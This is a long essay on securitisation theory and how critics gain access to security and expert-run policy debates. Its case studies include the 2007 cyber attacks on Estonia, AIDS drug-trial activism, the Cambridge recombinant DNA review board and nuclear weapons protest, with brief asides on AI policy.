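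Computer scientists had long worked on computer security, which to most of them meant writing programs with few serious bugs and making systems hard to break into. The 1991 report connected this work to national survival. It warned that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb, and that the country's luck would soon run out. In 1996 the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that often works for the US military, ran an exercise in which simulated attackers looted banks, crashed trains and planes and cut power to airbases. President Bush's 2003 cyber security strategy warned of growing danger, although it acknowledged that no large-scale attack had yet happened.

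During the Cold War, people could look at Hiroshima to understand what a nuclear war might be like. They had no comparable precedent for a cyber disaster, so they depended on specialists to tell them what was possible. The specialists disagreed, and military and commercial secrecy hid much of the evidence. Nissenbaum had written earlier that people who follow these debates learn that officials and companies withhold a great deal, and that published damage estimates may be wildly too high or too low for strategic reasons.

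Here the technical and security frames support each other. The security frame gives experts more authority because a grave danger seems too serious for amateurs to handle. When experts describe that danger in technical terms, it seems to be a fact about computers, and the security claim looks less political. Yet, as with reactor safety, technical facts cannot settle how much surveillance to accept, whether companies or taxpayers should pay for protection, or which networks to protect first.

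Hansen and Nissenbaum do not think computers are inherently more technical than the environment. They argue that people expect to know something about environmental issues and have watched scientists and campaigners dispute the evidence so often that they see some of them as political actors. Computer experts had not yet faced the same scrutiny. If this explanation is right, public disagreement among experts should weaken technification. Haas's theory of epistemic communities makes a similar prediction.

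Civil society groups can take part in a technified policy without gaining much power over it. The National Consumers League and other non-profit organisations were partners in OnGuard Online, a government website that taught Americans to protect their computers. Hansen and Nissenbaum suggest that such broad support may make resistance harder. Helping to deliver an official message may be useful, but on Arnstein's ladder it is closer to informing the public than to sharing decisions with it.

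Their case study is Estonia, where the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of the centre of Tallinn, the capital, in 2007. Many members of the Russian minority saw this as a threat to their status, and demonstrations led to 1,300 arrests and one death. Attackers then flooded Estonian websites with traffic and brought down the sites of the president, parliament, several news organisations and the two largest banks. The chairman of Estonia's cyber-defence committee called this "a kind of terrorism", and newspapers called it the first war in cyberspace. Press reports carried many statements from computer experts, including a claim that the attacks had infected up to a quarter of the world's computers.

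Hansen and Nissenbaum argue that this language excluded the possibility that some attackers had political grievances. The government's statements, at least as covered internationally, never mentioned the grievances of Russian Estonians, which left only technical questions about how to trace attackers and defend systems. But the securitisation only partly succeeded. Experts helped to weaken the claims, and one at a Washington research institute said that people who thought Estonia had been brought to its knees should "stop sniffing glue". Nobody could trace the attacks to the Russian state, and NATO did not treat them as an armed attack on a member, although it later backed a cyber defence centre in Tallinn.

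This evidence comes from official documents and press reports. These are good evidence of how officials and experts presented the danger, but weaker evidence that this kept anyone out of the debate, because they do not include cases of particular critics who asked for a hearing and did not get one.

### Objections to the model

Critics of the Copenhagen School have mostly accepted that security language matters but argued that the model leaves out too much. For example, the model makes the audience's acceptance of a security claim essential, but the 1998 book said little about who the audience was or how a researcher could tell when it had accepted the claim. *‘Securitization’ revisited* (Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, 2016) reviews the attempts to fill this gap. One scholar suggested treating a change of policy as a sign of acceptance, but if researchers infer the audience's agreement from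 the new policy, they can't then use that agreement to explain the policy.

A government may also face several audiences at once. Thierry Balzacq, one of the model's leading critics, argued in 2005 that a speaker has to fit the claim to the audience's experience and needs, so context matters as much as the words. The 2016 review recommends looking for the "enabling audience", whose agreement empowers the government to act. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support an invasion of Iraq, but he won a vote in Parliament, and the invasion went ahead. Protesters had considerable public support but could not stop the policy because the public was not the enabling audience. It is therefore important for outside critics to find out early whose consent the government needs.

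McDonald objects that the model focuses mainly on powerful speakers. Wæver wrote in 1995 that elites articulate security in an institutional voice. A researcher who starts from this view will study ministers and may overlook the people who dispute what they say. Lene Hansen had already argued in 2000 that the model overlooks people who cannot safely speak at all, such as women at risk of honour killings. A study of speech alone would miss them because the danger they face keeps them silent.

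The Paris School, a group of scholars associated with Didier Bigo, doubts that issues become security matters mainly through dramatic speeches. According to McDonald, they study routine practices such as surveillance and border controls, and the networks of police officers, soldiers and officials who carry them out. On this view, the naval blockade in the Tampa case may have been the visible end of a process that began years before. Australia had detention centres for asylum seekers well before 2001, and nationalist politicians had been describing asylum seekers as a danger since at least the mid-1990s.

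This objection matters for access because critics can answer a speech, but there may never be an announcement or a vote for them to oppose when securitisation happens through staffing, data-sharing and the gradual transfer of tasks to security agencies. By the time they notice, officials may regard the arrangement as normal. Researchers who want to know when critics lost access should therefore look at committee memberships and job descriptions as well as speeches.

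Defenders of the model can reply that Wæver has accepted that the idea of an audience needs a better definition, and that the 1998 book already mentioned historical conditions and the speaker's position. They can also say that a narrow concept is useful because it is precise. If every border check, photograph and speech counts as securitisation, it is hard to say what does not. The 2016 review argues that few scholars fit neatly into one school and that researchers can study both language and practice. This seems sensible, but it does not settle how much weight to give each in a particular case.

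The model also depends on there being a normal politics to suspend. McDonald observes that researchers have applied it mostly to Western liberal democracies, and that its division between politics and security looks more doubtful elsewhere. Even in a democracy, critics may have had no access to begin with. American nuclear policy, for example, was secret from the beginning, so it would be misleading to say that a later security frame closed it to critics.

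### The case for secrecy

Secrecy can also protect the public, including critics, because some information helps attackers. Someone who discovers a flaw in widely used software normally tells the manufacturer first and publishes later, often after 90 days, because immediate publication would give criminals a method of attack before users had a fix. The same reasoning applies to the location of guards, the identity of informants and a working recipe for a dangerous virus.

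The argument justifies withholding particular details from people who might misuse them or pass them on, for as long as the details remain dangerous, but it does not justify closing the whole debate. In 2011 two groups of scientists, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board at first recommended that journals leave out details of the methods, then changed its mind in 2012 after the scientists had revised their papers. Before the details were published, scientists and journalists were already arguing in public about whether anyone should do such experiments, and they didn't need the details to do so. In 1996 a National Research Council committee similarly concluded that the policy debate over encryption could reasonably take place without classified information.

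Outside critics have a harder time challenging a policy when the case for it depends on secret information. A government might say that it has to restrict an AI model because of how the model performed in a classified test. Publishing every test question could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass, but if the government publishes nothing, critics can't tell whether the restriction is sensible. The government could, for example, release a summary of the result or let independent reviewers with clearances check the evidence. Those reviewers help most if they can disagree publicly, even when they can't disclose their reasons.

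A security clearance lets a critic see the evidence but bars her from telling outsiders what she has learned. In Schattschneider's terms, she can join the fight only if she does not call in the bystanders. That may be worthwhile if officials are willing to listen, but she loses more than she gains if public pressure was her only source of influence.

Secrecy also gives officials a conflict of interest, since publication may embarrass the same people who decide what is too dangerous to publish. This is a reason to have someone else review their decisions and to have secrecy expire on a set date unless someone renews it. *Symposium introduction*, by the political theorist Rita Floyd, presents a theory of "just securitisation", which asks when treating an issue as a security matter is morally justified. One of its conditions is that the threat must be real, which an audience's acceptance cannot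 establish. Someone outside the government therefore needs to be able to test the claim that a threat exists.

### When critics make security claims

Critics also use security language. In the 1990s, Amnesty International campaigned against abuses of Kurds in Turkey under the title *Turkey: No Security Without Human Rights*. McDonald cites this as a case of challenging the government's idea of security without giving up the word. Amnesty could try to use the term's authority while disputing whose safety it should cover.

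Other critics claim to speak for something larger than a state. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, call this macrosecuritisation. Before that article, the Copenhagen School had concentrated on states and similar groups, partly because it is difficult to find an audience for claims about the whole world. A macrosecuritisation can change how people see smaller issues. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, show that the global threat of climate change has led people to see the ice sheet both as a danger to distant coasts and as endangered itself.

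Outside critics gain some advantages by claiming that something threatens all of humanity. No government has sole authority over the subject, so a scientist or campaigner can raise it without a government post and can seek allies in rival countries. An AI researcher who warns of human extinction has these advantages. But she cannot take exceptional measures herself, so she has to persuade governments, which are used to protecting nations. Officials may agree that AI is extremely dangerous and conclude that their own country must control the most powerful systems before a rival does. The researcher would then have helped to securitise AI without getting the policy she wanted, and might have no role in the agency that took it over.

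In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), Nathan Sears examines why powerful states so often fail to act together against threats to humanity. He attributes much of this failure to rivalry, which encourages leaders to put the nation's security ahead of humanity's. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but it could not agree on terms with the Soviet Union, and both countries built large arsenals. Appeals to humanity can still succeed, but a government that accepts the danger may not accept the campaigners' account of whom to protect.

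Speaking for humanity can also exclude people. Bertrand (2018), in *Can the subaltern securitize?*, argues that securitisation theory sets up a relationship in which some voices cannot be heard and others try to speak for them. A similar problem arises when campaigners say that everyone's survival is at stake. If they are right, other complaints about AI, such as those about unfair decisions on loans or jobs, can look like distractions, and the people who make those complaints may lose their place in the discussion, even if the campaigners want nobody excluded.

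### What desecuritisation would change

Desecuritisation means returning an issue from security treatment to ordinary political argument. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called it the best long-run option. For outside critics, it could mean more time to respond, more published evidence and hearings in institutions that admit the public. Critics would also find it easier to question a policy without seeming to help an enemy. They would still not be equal to everyone else in the debate, because money, party control and public attention would continue to matter.

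Taking an issue away from the military does not guarantee that critics gain access to the debate. Hansen and Nissenbaum distinguish desecuritisation from technification, which removes an issue from politics. If a government transferred the testing of AI models from an intelligence agency to a technical institute that published nothing and heard only from engineers, the issue would sound less alarming, but most critics would have no more access than before. A better sign of desecuritisation would be that opponents of the policy could see the main evidence, present their own and try to change the outcome.

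Whether critics should want desecuritisation depends on their goals. Opponents of a surveillance programme have reason to want it, since the emergency justifies the programme. Campaigners who think governments are doing too little about AI could lose the priority that comes with calling it a threat to survival. They might prefer riskification, with published safety thresholds and regular public reviews, because it keeps the danger on the agenda and gives critics some way to take part. Those who believe only a few years remain may find this too slow.

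## Case histories of critics in expert-run fields: AIDS drug trials and recombinant DNA

In two American disputes, people without scientific credentials gained a say in questions that experts had been settling among themselves. AIDS patients and their allies changed how the government tested drugs in the late 1980s. A decade earlier, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a board of residents whether Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) could safely conduct a new kind of genetic research.

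Case histories like these can establish the order of events and often show a mechanism, such as why an official who once ignored his critics later gave them seats on a committee. A single case is also enough to refute the claim that lay people can never contribute to technical decisions. But a case history can't show how often critics succeed, because it leaves out similar groups that tried and failed. In *The Construction of Lay Expertise*, the sociologist Steven Epstein (1995) warned that lay people do not usually take part in science as much as AIDS activists did. Famous successes also attract a lot of research. Epstein's article had 1,654 citations on Google Scholar by June 2024, according to Joubert's encyclopedia entry of the same name, and it is hard to think of a failed campaign that scholars have studied as closely.

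### How AIDS activists got in

In 1984 the US government announced that scientists had found the virus, now called HIV, that causes AIDS. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), then set up trials of drugs against it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which drugs could go on sale. Patients were subjects in the trials but had no say in their design. In 1986 John James, a former computer programmer who edited a newsletter called AIDS Treatment News, complained that companies, bureaucrats and doctors had all taken part in the decisions, and argued that people with AIDS had to take part too.

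The trial rules gave patients good reason to want a say in how trials were run. In *Impure Science*, Epstein (1996) describes Terry Sutton, a San Francisco activist who was going blind from a viral infection. Researchers would not let him join a trial of a drug for the infection because he had already tried a different one. Other researchers, who were comparing AZT, the first approved HIV drug, with a placebo, refused to let participants take medicine that might prevent a deadly form of pneumonia.

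Patients first bypassed the approval system through "buyers clubs", which imported unapproved drugs and sold them cheaply. In early 1987 activists in New York founded the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP), which soon had chapters in many other cities. On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters gathered outside the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, some of them lying on the ground with mock tombstones. ACT UP had produced a 35-page handbook on how the agency approved drugs. When a small group of activists met FDA officials two weeks later, they set aside most of their forty or so demands and concentrated on a few they understood well.

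By then the activists had realised that faster approval would achieve little if there were few drugs to approve, so they turned to NIAID and its trials. This required much more technical knowledge. Iris Long, an ACT UP member who had worked as a pharmaceutical chemist for twenty years, taught the others, but most of the leading activists were new to science. Mark Harrington, who had studied German critical theory at Harvard and was writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to learn. The list grew into a fifty-page glossary for other members. Brenda Lein, in San Francisco, read a foot-high stack of papers about ten times before it began to make sense.

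At an international AIDS conference in Montreal in June 1989, the activists disrupted the opening ceremony and handed out their own research agenda. Susan Ellenberg, NIAID's chief statistician for the trials, disagreed with much of the document, but some of its proposals seemed so sensible that she was surprised her colleagues were not already following them. With the consent of NIAID's director, Anthony Fauci, she invited ACT UP and other groups to join a working group of statisticians discussing how to run AIDS trials.

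Epstein reports that by the mid-1990s, activists had become full voting members of the NIH committees that oversaw AIDS drug development. They also sat on hospital review boards and took part in FDA meetings on new drugs.

### Why researchers listened

Learning the science got activists a hearing, because researchers' standards required them to answer a good argument whoever made it. Lein said people took her for an ignorant street activist when she walked in with a mohawk and seven earrings, but took her more seriously once she spoke. Douglas Richman, a virologist, recalled a lecture by Harrington so inaccurate that he would have punished a medical student for it. He later regarded Harrington as an important contributor. Richman and other researchers gave their accounts after several years of working with activists, so they may have made the change sound smoother than it was.

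Knowledge alone would probably not have been enough, but activists also claimed to speak for the patients whom the trials needed. Researchers could not test a drug unless enough people enrolled and followed the rules, and many patients were unwilling to do either. Some lied about their medical history to get into a trial, and others secretly took additional drugs or dropped out when they found they were on the placebo. Researchers also turned willing people away. Epstein describes one New York site that screened 150 people for a trial of the drug ddI and found only three who met the entry rules. Fauci said activists probably had a better feel than the investigators for which trials would work. Activists could also summon hundreds of demonstrators if researchers ignored them.

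AIDS activists combined ethical and methodological arguments. Ethicists had previously worried mainly about protecting people from dangerous experiments, but the activists argued that access to a promising drug was a benefit, so it was unfair to offer it mostly to middle-class white men. They also made a scientific argument that researchers had to answer even if the one about fairness did not persuade them. A trial with a narrow group of patients, they said, provides little evidence of how a drug will work in everyone else.

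Finally, the activists took sides in an existing dispute among researchers. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a Yale professor, had distinguished between "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients to get a clean answer, and "pragmatic" trials, which include the varied and complicated patients whom doctors actually treat. The activists favoured pragmatic trials, as did David Byar, a statistician at the National Cancer Institute. Byar argued that if researchers assigned patients to the treatment and comparison groups at random, the patients could take other medicines without spoiling the trial. Randomisation tends to spread differences between patients evenly across the groups. With Byar's support, the activists could now argue for pragmatic trials on scientific grounds as well as compassionate ones.

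This fits Haas's expectation that outsiders gain access when experts disagree in public. Epstein's article is also the classic study of lay expertise, sociologists' term for the specialist competence that people without formal credentials acquire and get others to recognise. Collins and Evans, however, would say that Harrington had simply become an expert.

### What changed, and how much the activists caused

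Patients gained several new ways to get drugs. In July 1988 the FDA began to let people import small quantities of unapproved AIDS drugs for their own use. In 1989 Fauci backed a "parallel track", which would give free experimental drugs to patients who could not or would not join a trial, once the drugs had passed initial safety tests. That year the FDA also approved an inhaled form of the drug pentamidine to prevent pneumonia. The evidence came from trials that community doctors and patient groups ran after NIAID had taken more than a year to start its own. According to Epstein, the FDA had never before approved a drug based on community research alone.

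Researchers also changed the design of trials, widening the entry criteria, seeking more varied participants and letting people take other medicines during a trial. In October 1990 the New England Journal of Medicine published two articles that endorsed much of what activists had asked for. In one, Byar and other statisticians called for flexible entry rules and for patients' organisations to help plan trials. In the other, Thomas Merigan, an AIDS researcher at Stanford, argued that every group in a trial should receive care as good as the best available, including treatment for the infections that AIDS makes more likely.

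Activists were not the only people behind these reforms. By March 1987, when ACT UP had barely formed, the FDA had already announced a plan to give dying patients easier access to unapproved drugs. Conservatives who wanted less regulation of the drug industry were pressing for similar changes, with support from the Wall Street Journal. Many of the trial reforms were also standard in cancer research, and statisticians who had moved from cancer to AIDS were trying to introduce them. Ellenberg said she had been confident that the statisticians would eventually persuade the investigators. If she was right, activists mainly made the changes to trial design happen sooner, which mattered a great deal to people with a fatal disease.

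The evidence of influence is stronger for the parallel track. Jim Eigo and other New York activists developed the idea, which conflicted with the prevailing view that nobody would join a trial if they could get the drug elsewhere. Fauci said he had changed his mind about this. He described himself as going out on a limb, and his colleagues in Washington were astonished.

Influential activists were sometimes wrong. In 1989 Project Inform, a San Francisco patient group, ran its own trial of the drug Compound Q, with 42 participants and no placebo group. Two participants fell into comas. Martin Delaney, who led the group, defended the study as closer to real life than an official trial, but admitted in 1990 that getting answers took much longer than he had expected.

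Pressure for quick results may also have encouraged doctors to prescribe AZT too early. In August 1989 NIAID stopped a trial in people who had HIV but no symptoms, because participants on placebo were about twice as likely to fall ill as those on AZT. US officials soon recommended AZT for this group. Martin Hirsch, one of the researchers, said the results left them no choice, but he also said they would have faced fury if they had continued. British, Irish and French researchers kept a similar trial going until 1993 and found no lasting benefit from starting early. Activists were less vocal in Britain, but British doctors were also more sceptical of new treatments and had fewer AIDS patients, so we can't say how much of the difference was due to activism.

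### The gap between expert activists and everyone else

The activists who learned the science grew apart from those who had not. Epstein distinguishes "lay expert" from "lay lay" activists, following Gilbert Elbaz, who studied ACT UP in New York. Spending time with researchers changed the lay experts' views. In 1988 Harrington, Eigo and others wrote that it was unethical to give a placebo to anyone seriously ill. By 1994 nearly all treatment activists accepted placebos for conditions without an effective treatment.

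Some fellow activists thought the expert activists had become conservative and lost touch with the people they spoke for. Others resented that white men seemed to have the best access to officials. These tensions contributed to splits in AIDS organisations in several cities around 1990. Epstein found little or no evidence that officials had co-opted the expert activists in any fundamental sense. Their change of mind about placebos has an innocent explanation, since a short placebo trial can be the quickest way to find out whether a drug works. But a member who had joined to oppose placebos and had not attended the meetings with statisticians could easily have seen the change as a betrayal.

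It was also unclear whom the activists represented. Elbaz surveyed 413 members of ACT UP in New York and found that 80% were men, 78% were white and 35% had done at least some postgraduate study. Michelle Roland, a San Francisco activist who later went to medical school, said, "I never represented 'people with AIDS.' I represented activists."

Enrollment in the trials was also unequal. In 1989 the Los Angeles Times obtained NIAID's records and compared the people in NIAID's trials with the overall population of people with AIDS. The figures for women come from a study that New York activists presented in 1991.

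| Group | Share of US AIDS cases | Share of trial participants |
|---|---|---|
| Black and Latino people | 42% | 20% |
| People who injected drugs | 28% | 11% |
| Women | 9.8% | 6.7% |

Activists campaigned to close these gaps, which they had not created. NIAID had no trial units in five of the thirteen cities with the most cases, and many researchers thought people who injected drugs would not keep appointments. Some people also had reason to stay away from trials. Many black Americans remembered the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Not everyone with the disease shared the activists' view that access to experiments was a benefit.

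Epstein's evidence has a similar bias. Eric Feldman's review, *AIDS and Objectivity*, in Issues in Science and Technology, praised *Impure Science* but noted that it treats "AIDS activists" as a single group while concentrating on gay activists from particular organisations. It also noted that the book pays almost no attention to countries outside the United States. The movement might have looked less successful if the book had included the experience of a drug user in Houston, where NIAID had no trial unit.

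### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms, for example by putting a gene from an animal into a bacterium. In the early 1970s some of the biologists who developed the technique worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread disease. They asked colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments, and in February 1975 researchers from many countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume them.

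Scientists ran the meeting, and the National Research Council lists the molecular biologists Paul Berg, David Baltimore and Sydney Brenner among the organisers. A few lawyers spoke and journalists attended, but the organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of humans off the agenda, leaving the question of how to do the experiments safely. The participants agreed to match safety precautions to the likely danger of each experiment and to postpone the most dangerous ones. In June 1976 the NIH turned this approach into guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4.

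There is a good case for the narrow agenda. The scientists acted before anyone was known to have come to harm, and they reached agreement in a few days. They might not have done so if they had also tried to settle the ethics of altering human genes. But people who wanted to do the research had decided which objections were relevant. Someone who thought the work should not happen at all, or who worried about who would control it, could get no answer from a discussion of laboratory containment.

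### The Cambridge review board

Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, the second most secure type, in the middle of Cambridge. Several scientists objected, including George Wald, a Nobel Prize winner at Harvard, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, sided with them. The city council held two public hearings in the summer of 1976. According to *Current Opinion* in Science for the People, a magazine for scientists critical of the research, the council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. It also set up a board to examine the hazards.

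The critics had moved the issue to a new venue, but they did not get seats in it. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained that he had rejected a board that included supporters and opponents because each side would try to win over the neutral members. He had also rejected a board of scientists. Scientists were the ones who disagreed about the danger, he wrote, and it would be hard to find any who had not made up their minds. He chose eight residents who were not involved in the dispute, including a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, a nun who worked for a Catholic hospital, a public health nurse and two doctors.

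The board could hire consultants, inspect plans for the laboratories and request reports from the universities' safety committees. It heard from scientists on both sides. But Sullivan had asked it only to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Like the Asilomar conference, it had no authority to ask whether genetic engineering was wise. In this respect, Wynne's complaint that experts define the question before the public arrives applies to Cambridge too, although a city official defined the question there.

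In January 1977 the board recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's article in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that the most important precaution required every P3 experiment to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside the laboratory. The board had taken this idea from a University of Michigan study. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought the requirement was stricter than necessary and doubted that other laboratories had to follow it. Meselson and Wald disagreed about the research, but both praised the board's work. Vellucci asked for a 90-day extension of the moratorium and got 30 days.

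The council adopted the recommendations unanimously in February, after voting down Vellucci's proposal for a complete ban (Dalton, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*). Vellucci voted for them but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. The city also created a five-member Biohazards Committee to oversee the research. The National Library of Medicine notes that the new law also went further than the NIH guidelines by requiring safety training and giving laboratory technicians a place on the universities' safety committees.

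The board could formally only advise the city's health commissioner, a role Arnstein would have placed well below the rungs where citizens have real power, but the council accepted all its proposals. Opponents of the research gained a public inquiry and a delay of about seven months, but not the outcome they wanted. The delay also mattered less than it might have because, although some of MIT's laboratories were ready, Harvard's would not be finished until May or June.

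Local oversight continued after the vote. *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals* (Dahl, 1977) reported that in December 1977 three former members of the board advised the new committee to review the research broadly. That same month The Harvard Crimson (1977) covered a crowded NIH meeting on whether to relax the national guidelines. The NIH relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents failed to happen. Cambridge became one of the world's largest centres of biotechnology. The board did not drive the industry away, but it is hard to know whether clear local rules helped to attract it, because Cambridge also had Harvard and MIT.

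### What the two cases had in common

In both cases the experts needed something that other people could refuse. AIDS researchers needed patients to enrol and follow the rules, while Harvard and MIT needed permission from the city where their laboratories were. The city's power had limits. Barbara Ackermann, a councillor who supported the board's proposals, said that scientists who could not work in their laboratories would work in their basements in Belmont, a nearby suburb. But moving would have been expensive, and waiting for the board was a fairly small burden.

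Critics of other technologies have often lacked this power. The Atomic Energy Commission could license a reactor over the objections of nearby residents. The scientists at Asilomar could agree on their rules without asking anyone outside their field. Similarly, an AI company does not need a campaigner's permission to train a model, though it may need a town's permission to build a data centre. Epstein saw that AIDS activists might soon face the same difficulty. In the early 1990s some of them turned from drug trials to basic research on how HIV damages the immune system. Laboratory scientists could do much of this work without patients' cooperation, and Epstein was unsure whether activists would have anything special to contribute.

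Researchers need patients to test every new drug, but that need alone does not give patients influence over how trials are run. Epstein wrote in 1995 that no other patient group had challenged the methods of clinical trials in nearly as much depth as AIDS activists had. By then, more than 180 groups had joined a national breast cancer coalition, and some of its members had learned directly from AIDS activists. The AIDS movement had unusual advantages. Gay communities already had organisations, money and many highly educated members, and most people with HIV stayed well for years after a positive test, which gave them time to organise.

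The experts in both cases also disagreed publicly. Sullivan cited their disagreement as his reason for keeping scientists off the board, and Byar's support helped activists answer the charge that they were asking for bad science.

Both groups could get the evidence without a security clearance and had time to study it. Harrington could read the trial protocols, and the Cambridge board could ask for the plans of a laboratory while the moratorium blocked the experiments.

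## Case histories of critics in security fields: nuclear weapons, encryption and landmines

Critics of nuclear weapons have never been able to read the war plans they object to. The American government also kept much of its encryption policy secret in the 1990s, and armies have usually regarded the choice of weapons as theirs alone to make. Outsiders still helped to limit nuclear tests and missile defences, defeat a government encryption scheme and secure a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Like AIDS activism, these cases are well-known successes or partial successes, and they have the same limits as evidence.

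### Why nuclear protest comes and goes

Some people are always campaigning against nuclear weapons, but most of the time few others join them. In August 2023 activists marched to a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that makes nuclear weapons parts. Only a couple of dozen people seem to have turned up, even though a film about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime bomb laboratory, was filling cinemas. The sociologist David Meyer uses this example in *How to Save the World*, a review of American citizen campaigns, and asks why protest about nuclear weapons occasionally becomes enormous.

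Meyer looks for the answer in disputes among experts. Specialists on nuclear policy always disagree about something, but they usually keep the argument to themselves because each faction expects a hearing and trusts the others not to make a terrible mistake. A new weapon, fresh evidence of danger or the collapse of arms talks can destroy that confidence. The experts who are losing inside the government then turn to the public. As Schattschneider argued, the losers in a conflict have a reason to widen it, and Meyer suspects that these experts act more from desperation than from faith in democracy. Campaigners who have been saying similar things for years suddenly have allies whom officials and journalists find harder to ignore.

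In Meyer's account, protest fades once institutions appear able to manage the problem, even if they have not solved it. When a president reopens arms talks, for example, protest seems less urgent. The coalition also becomes harder to hold together, because people who agreed on a slogan may disagree about treaty terms.

The first wave of concern fits only part of this account. In 1945 some of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb set up organisations, lobbied politicians and tried to alert the public. The wave ended after a few years when, as Meyer himself writes, people in the West came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war. That sounds more like securitisation, with the Soviet Union as the threat, than reassurance.

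### Three nuclear campaigns

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists then argued publicly about how dangerous fallout was. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In St Louis, volunteers collected children's milk teeth so that researchers could measure strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests. Many campaigners wanted an end to all testing as a step towards disarmament.

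The campaign won the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. (Meyer mistakenly writes that underwater tests remained legal.) Underground tests could continue, and Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after the treaty. The campaign had reduced the danger to health that worried people most, but it had not reduced the arms race.

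The next large dispute was about anti-ballistic missiles, or ABMs, which are meant to shoot down incoming missiles. The Johnson administration announced an ABM system in 1967. Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, physicists who had both advised the government, argued in Scientific American in 1968 that an enemy could defeat it with cheap decoys. Residents of cities such as Boston and Chicago objected when the army chose sites nearby. President Nixon moved the sites away from the cities in 1969, but the Senate still split 50–50 that summer on an amendment to stop the system.

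The campaigners had different aims. Some opposed missile defence because they thought it would weaken deterrence, which depends on each side being able to destroy the other. Others hoped stopping ABMs would be the first step towards ending the arms race. The 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union allowed each country only two ABM sites. This was a considerable success for the first group, but Meyer says peace activists could not easily boast about it because the treaty helped preserve mutual deterrence.

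By the early 1980s, the Senate had not ratified the latest arms control treaty with the Soviet Union, and members of the Reagan administration spoke of being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. Experts who favoured arms control had lost much of their influence. The nuclear freeze campaign asked both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Meyer argues that earlier governments had overcome protest by replacing the fear of nuclear war with the fear of nuclear-armed opponents. The freeze was designed to address the second fear by limiting American weapons only if the Soviet Union accepted the same limits.

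Hundreds of thousands of people, perhaps a million, demonstrated in New York in June 1982. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution the following year. The freeze never happened, but Reagan began to say publicly that nobody could win a nuclear war, and his administration returned to arms talks. The movement then declined, although military spending was still rising and NATO was placing new missiles in Europe. Scholars disagree about how much the campaign contributed to later arms reductions.

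All three campaigns had few venues where they could challenge policy. Critics of nuclear power could use planning laws and the courts to delay a reactor. But Meyer points out that state and local governments have no direct control over nuclear weapons, and even judges and members of Congress usually have only indirect influence. Partly in response to political pressure, the government set up an independent arms control agency in 1961, which gave some officials a permanent reason to argue for restraint. But Meyer thinks established arms control also protected the arms race from protest, because presidents could answer critics by pointing to the negotiations.

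Meyer's theory is hard to test. Some nuclear experts probably feel ignored at any given time, so a researcher who starts from a large protest can usually find a split that came before it. A fairer test would record disagreements among experts as they happened and count those that led to no movement. Arms control was also collapsing in 2023, yet few people marched in Oak Ridge. Protest may also widen divisions among officials, and Meyer accepts that causation runs in both directions. Since political leaders rarely credit protesters, he looks for policy changes that are hard to explain without the protests. This method is sensible, but it depends on how thoroughly the researcher has ruled out other explanations.

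### Questions that did not fit the experts' language

AIDS activists got a hearing partly by learning the researchers' language. Carol Cohn learned the language of nuclear strategy and described the experience in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals* (1987). In the summer of 1984 she joined 47 other college teachers on a two-week course taught by civilian strategists who moved in and out of government. She then spent a year at the strategists' university centre, attending lectures, talking to analysts and interviewing graduate students.

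Cohn first asked her questions in ordinary English, to test whether a well-informed person could do so and still be taken seriously. However complex the question, the men treated her as ignorant or simple-minded. When she began to use terms such as "escalation dominance", they gave her long, detailed answers. But the better she got at using their language, the harder she found it to say what she thought. Anyone who said "peace" sounded like a soft-headed activist, and the closest term in the strategists' vocabulary was "strategic stability", which refers to a balance of weapons.

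One of Cohn's examples comes from a magazine article about two hypothetical countries with only single-warhead missiles. An attacker would need roughly two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo, so a country that struck first would use up more missiles than it destroyed. The article concluded that the aggressor would end up "worse off" than its victim. This is correct as a count of remaining missiles, but Cohn pointed out that perhaps a thousand nuclear bombs would just have exploded in the victim's country.

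The strategists regarded questions about human suffering, and about whether the weapons protected anyone, as separate questions outside their expertise. They did not tell Cohn that these questions were unimportant. Their position would have been reasonable if someone else with equal standing had been answering them. But Cohn complained that the strategists' language had become almost the only acceptable way to discuss how to achieve security.

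This is one person's account of one institution. The men may have dismissed Cohn because she was a newcomer, or because she was a woman in an almost entirely male field. Changing her vocabulary probably made some difference, since she was still a woman afterwards, but by then she also knew more. The article is still discussed, and Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, explores how it shaped her own career and what it can offer in a new nuclear age.

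Cohn doubted that mastering the strategists' language would give critics much power. She suspected that governments usually chose weapons for other reasons and then used strategic theory to justify the choice. If she was right, a critic could out-argue every analyst at the centre without changing which weapons governments chose. Her evidence does not settle this, because she observed how strategists talked and not how governments made decisions.

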